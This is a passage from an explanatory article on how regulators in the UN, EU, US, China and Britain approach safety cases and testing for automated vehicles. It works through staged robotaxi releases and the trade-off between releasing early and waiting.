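According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. One reason for this approach is that the technology is changing rapidly. HORIBA MIRA cited this, along with the industry's lack of a standard method of proving safety, when it advised against prescriptive approval of low-speed automated vehicles.

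Many requirements also do not fit a single test. Op den Camp and de Gelder distinguish a rule on following distance, which a tester can check in each run, from a rule against causing foreseeable and preventable collisions, which requires someone to argue which collisions meet that description. The drafters also needed a text that could work both in countries that approve cars before sale and in countries that let manufacturers certify their own.

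The EU's earlier rules kept more of the old approach. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) combines the manufacturer's safety documentation with ten groups of tests, seven on a track and three on the road. A French paper by IRT SystemX (2020) had proposed a similar split, testing dangerous maneuvers on closed sites and ordinary driving on open roads.

The EU text also suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the American rate. By the 3/n limit, a developer would need to drive 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death to demonstrate this, so even a regulator with a numerical target ends up relying on a safety argument.

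### The United States and China

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal standard covers the safety of an ADS. NHTSA can investigate and seek recalls after release. Sidley notes that federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, which makes it hard to turn a safety case into a standard. The United States voted for the GTR, but Sidley considers it almost certain not to become US regulation.

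In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked for public comments, including on how the rules might affect innovation. In July it began updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, testing and driverless deployment. Comments are open until 31 July 2027. For now, the states have much of the control over release. California, for example, issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment.

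SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes three checks in China's binding rule: a review of the company's ability to manage safety, an audit of its safety dossier, and third-party tests in simulation, on a proving ground and on roads. The standard also includes scenarios based on Chinese traffic. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

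If the invented company launched in an American state with light rules, it could decide for itself that its rain evidence was good enough. In China, someone outside the company would have to test the car first. The Chinese scheme protects better against selective testing, although companies can tune their systems to any published scenarios, as Euro NCAP found. Britain is building a third kind of scheme, in which Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects UN standards to inform technical approval. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds national authorization, operator licensing and supervision in use.

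### Staged release

Whatever the law requires, a developer can limit the harm from a mistaken safety case by starting small. The conditions in this invented plan are fixed in advance, since a company that has already announced a launch date has every reason to explain bad results away:

| Stage | Condition for moving on | Condition for pulling back |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cars with safety drivers, in all the city's weather | Engineers can explain every takeover, and simulated replays show no unresolved collision | The same dangerous fault returns after a repair |
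| 10 driverless cars with staff as passengers, on dry days in one district | 50,000 miles without a serious traffic violation | Any injury that a careful driver would have avoided |
| 50 driverless cars carrying the public, in dry weather, day and night | At most two police-reportable crashes in 675,000 miles | Six such crashes |
| The same cars in moderate rain | Evidence supports every claim in the rain safety case, including the one on standing water | One failure to recognize deep water |

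The third stage takes 90 days if each car drives 150 miles a day. Human drivers would have about 2.2 police-reported crashes over the stage's total mileage. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 3% chance of six or more crashes, and a fleet three times as dangerous would have a 66% chance. A fleet ten times as dangerous would almost certainly be caught, after an average of at most about 22 crashes. If that fleet had 2,000 cars instead of 50, it would average nearly 900 crashes in the same 90 days.

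Small stages are much worse at confirming that a system is good. A fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers still has an 18% chance of meeting the condition for moving on. Ninety dry days provide no evidence about rain, so the last stage needs its own safety argument. The recommendations for public-road tests from FAME (2026), a European project on automated driving, include a separate safety assessment for extending the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to drive.

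Regulators can also approve systems in stages. In March 2026, the European Commission began lifting its limit on production numbers, starting with automated valet parking, in which cars park themselves at very low speed. Withdrawing a service is harder in practice because customers and investors notice, but it does happen. Waymo, for example, suspended service in four cities because of flooding.

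### Developers' evidence and independent tests

Developers argue that they have to produce most of the evidence themselves. They have the recordings, the simulator and the engineers who know where the system is weak, and an outside laboratory could not repeat 100,000 simulated runs on a track. Critics object that developers also set their own tests, as Waymo did for collision avoidance, and choose which results to show.

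Independent testers could address part of this problem by spot-checking the developer's predictions, as Euro NCAP does, instead of repeating every test. If the predictions are wrong in 10% of cases, 30 random checks will find at least one error about 96% of the time. Spot-checking tests the developer's evidence and needs far fewer runs than measuring a crash rate. The competency exam that Liu and colleagues propose would add a public minimum standard.

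Fixed tests have advantages over safety cases. Everyone faces the same task, an official with modest resources can enforce the result, and the public can understand it. A safety case is long, partly confidential and written by people who want the system approved. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when a fire destroyed it over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found the safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

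A robotaxi developer with millions of incident-free miles in dry weather could easily make the same mistake about rain. A fixed rain test would not have solved the problem either, since a car could pass under sprinklers and still drive into a flood. The stronger design requires every system to pass fixed tests, whatever its developer argues, and lets an assessor challenge the rest of the safety case. Regulation No. 185 gives assessors some of that power, but how well it works will depend on their skill. Cars run by a single neural network will be harder to assess, because, as Japan told the October meeting, their decisions are difficult to inspect or reproduce.

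### Releasing early or waiting

The UN's standard of a competent and careful driver is stricter than positive risk balance, a more common yardstick. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe positive risk balance as requiring automated cars to cause fewer injuries and deaths than human-driven ones. But the human average includes drunk drivers. If they account for 30% of deaths and 1% of miles (the second figure is a guess), everyone else's death rate per mile is about 71% of the average. A car with a death rate 10% below average would then have a positive risk balance, but its death rate would still be about a quarter higher than that of sober drivers.

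Kalra and Groves (2017), in the RAND report *The Enemy of Good*, argued for releasing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than the average driver. They compared releasing the cars when they are 10% safer with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives over the long term in every future they modeled, in many cases more than half a million. Slightly safer cars save some lives immediately, and in the model, earlier release also makes the cars improve sooner.

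A developer can't easily know that its car is 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, demonstrating even a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles of driving. If the developer is wrong and its cars are 10% more dangerous, early release causes additional deaths until someone discovers the error.

The size of that harm depends on how quickly the fleet grows. Suppose a fleet is twice as deadly as human drivers. There would be about an 80% chance of detecting this from the death count within about 840 million miles. Over that distance, about ten more people would die than if humans had been driving. By comparison, cars 10% safer than human drivers would save about 390 lives a year if they took over a tenth of American driving. On these figures, a cautious early release looks better than a long wait. But the calculation assumes that the company watches the death count, that regulators can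 stop the release, and that no software update changes the death rate in the meantime.

It also counts total deaths without distinguishing who is killed. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), Koopman objects that a lower total can hide a transfer of risk to vulnerable people. If total deaths fell from 100 to 90 while pedestrian deaths rose from 18 to 30, the car would count as 10% safer, although pedestrians never agreed to the exchange and get little of the benefit. A developer can check for this by setting separate limits for pedestrians and cyclists, as Waymo does in its collision tests.

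Early release can also delay the benefits it is meant to bring. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that a backlash after a serious crash could stop the industry and lead to more deaths in the end. Cruise's robotaxi service shut down in the aftermath of a 2023 incident in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

The case for waiting has weakened for Waymo since 2017. Its injury record on city streets is good enough that delaying the same service in a similar city would probably lead to more injuries. That record does not show how safe a new company's cars are, or how well Waymo's cars will drive on snow.
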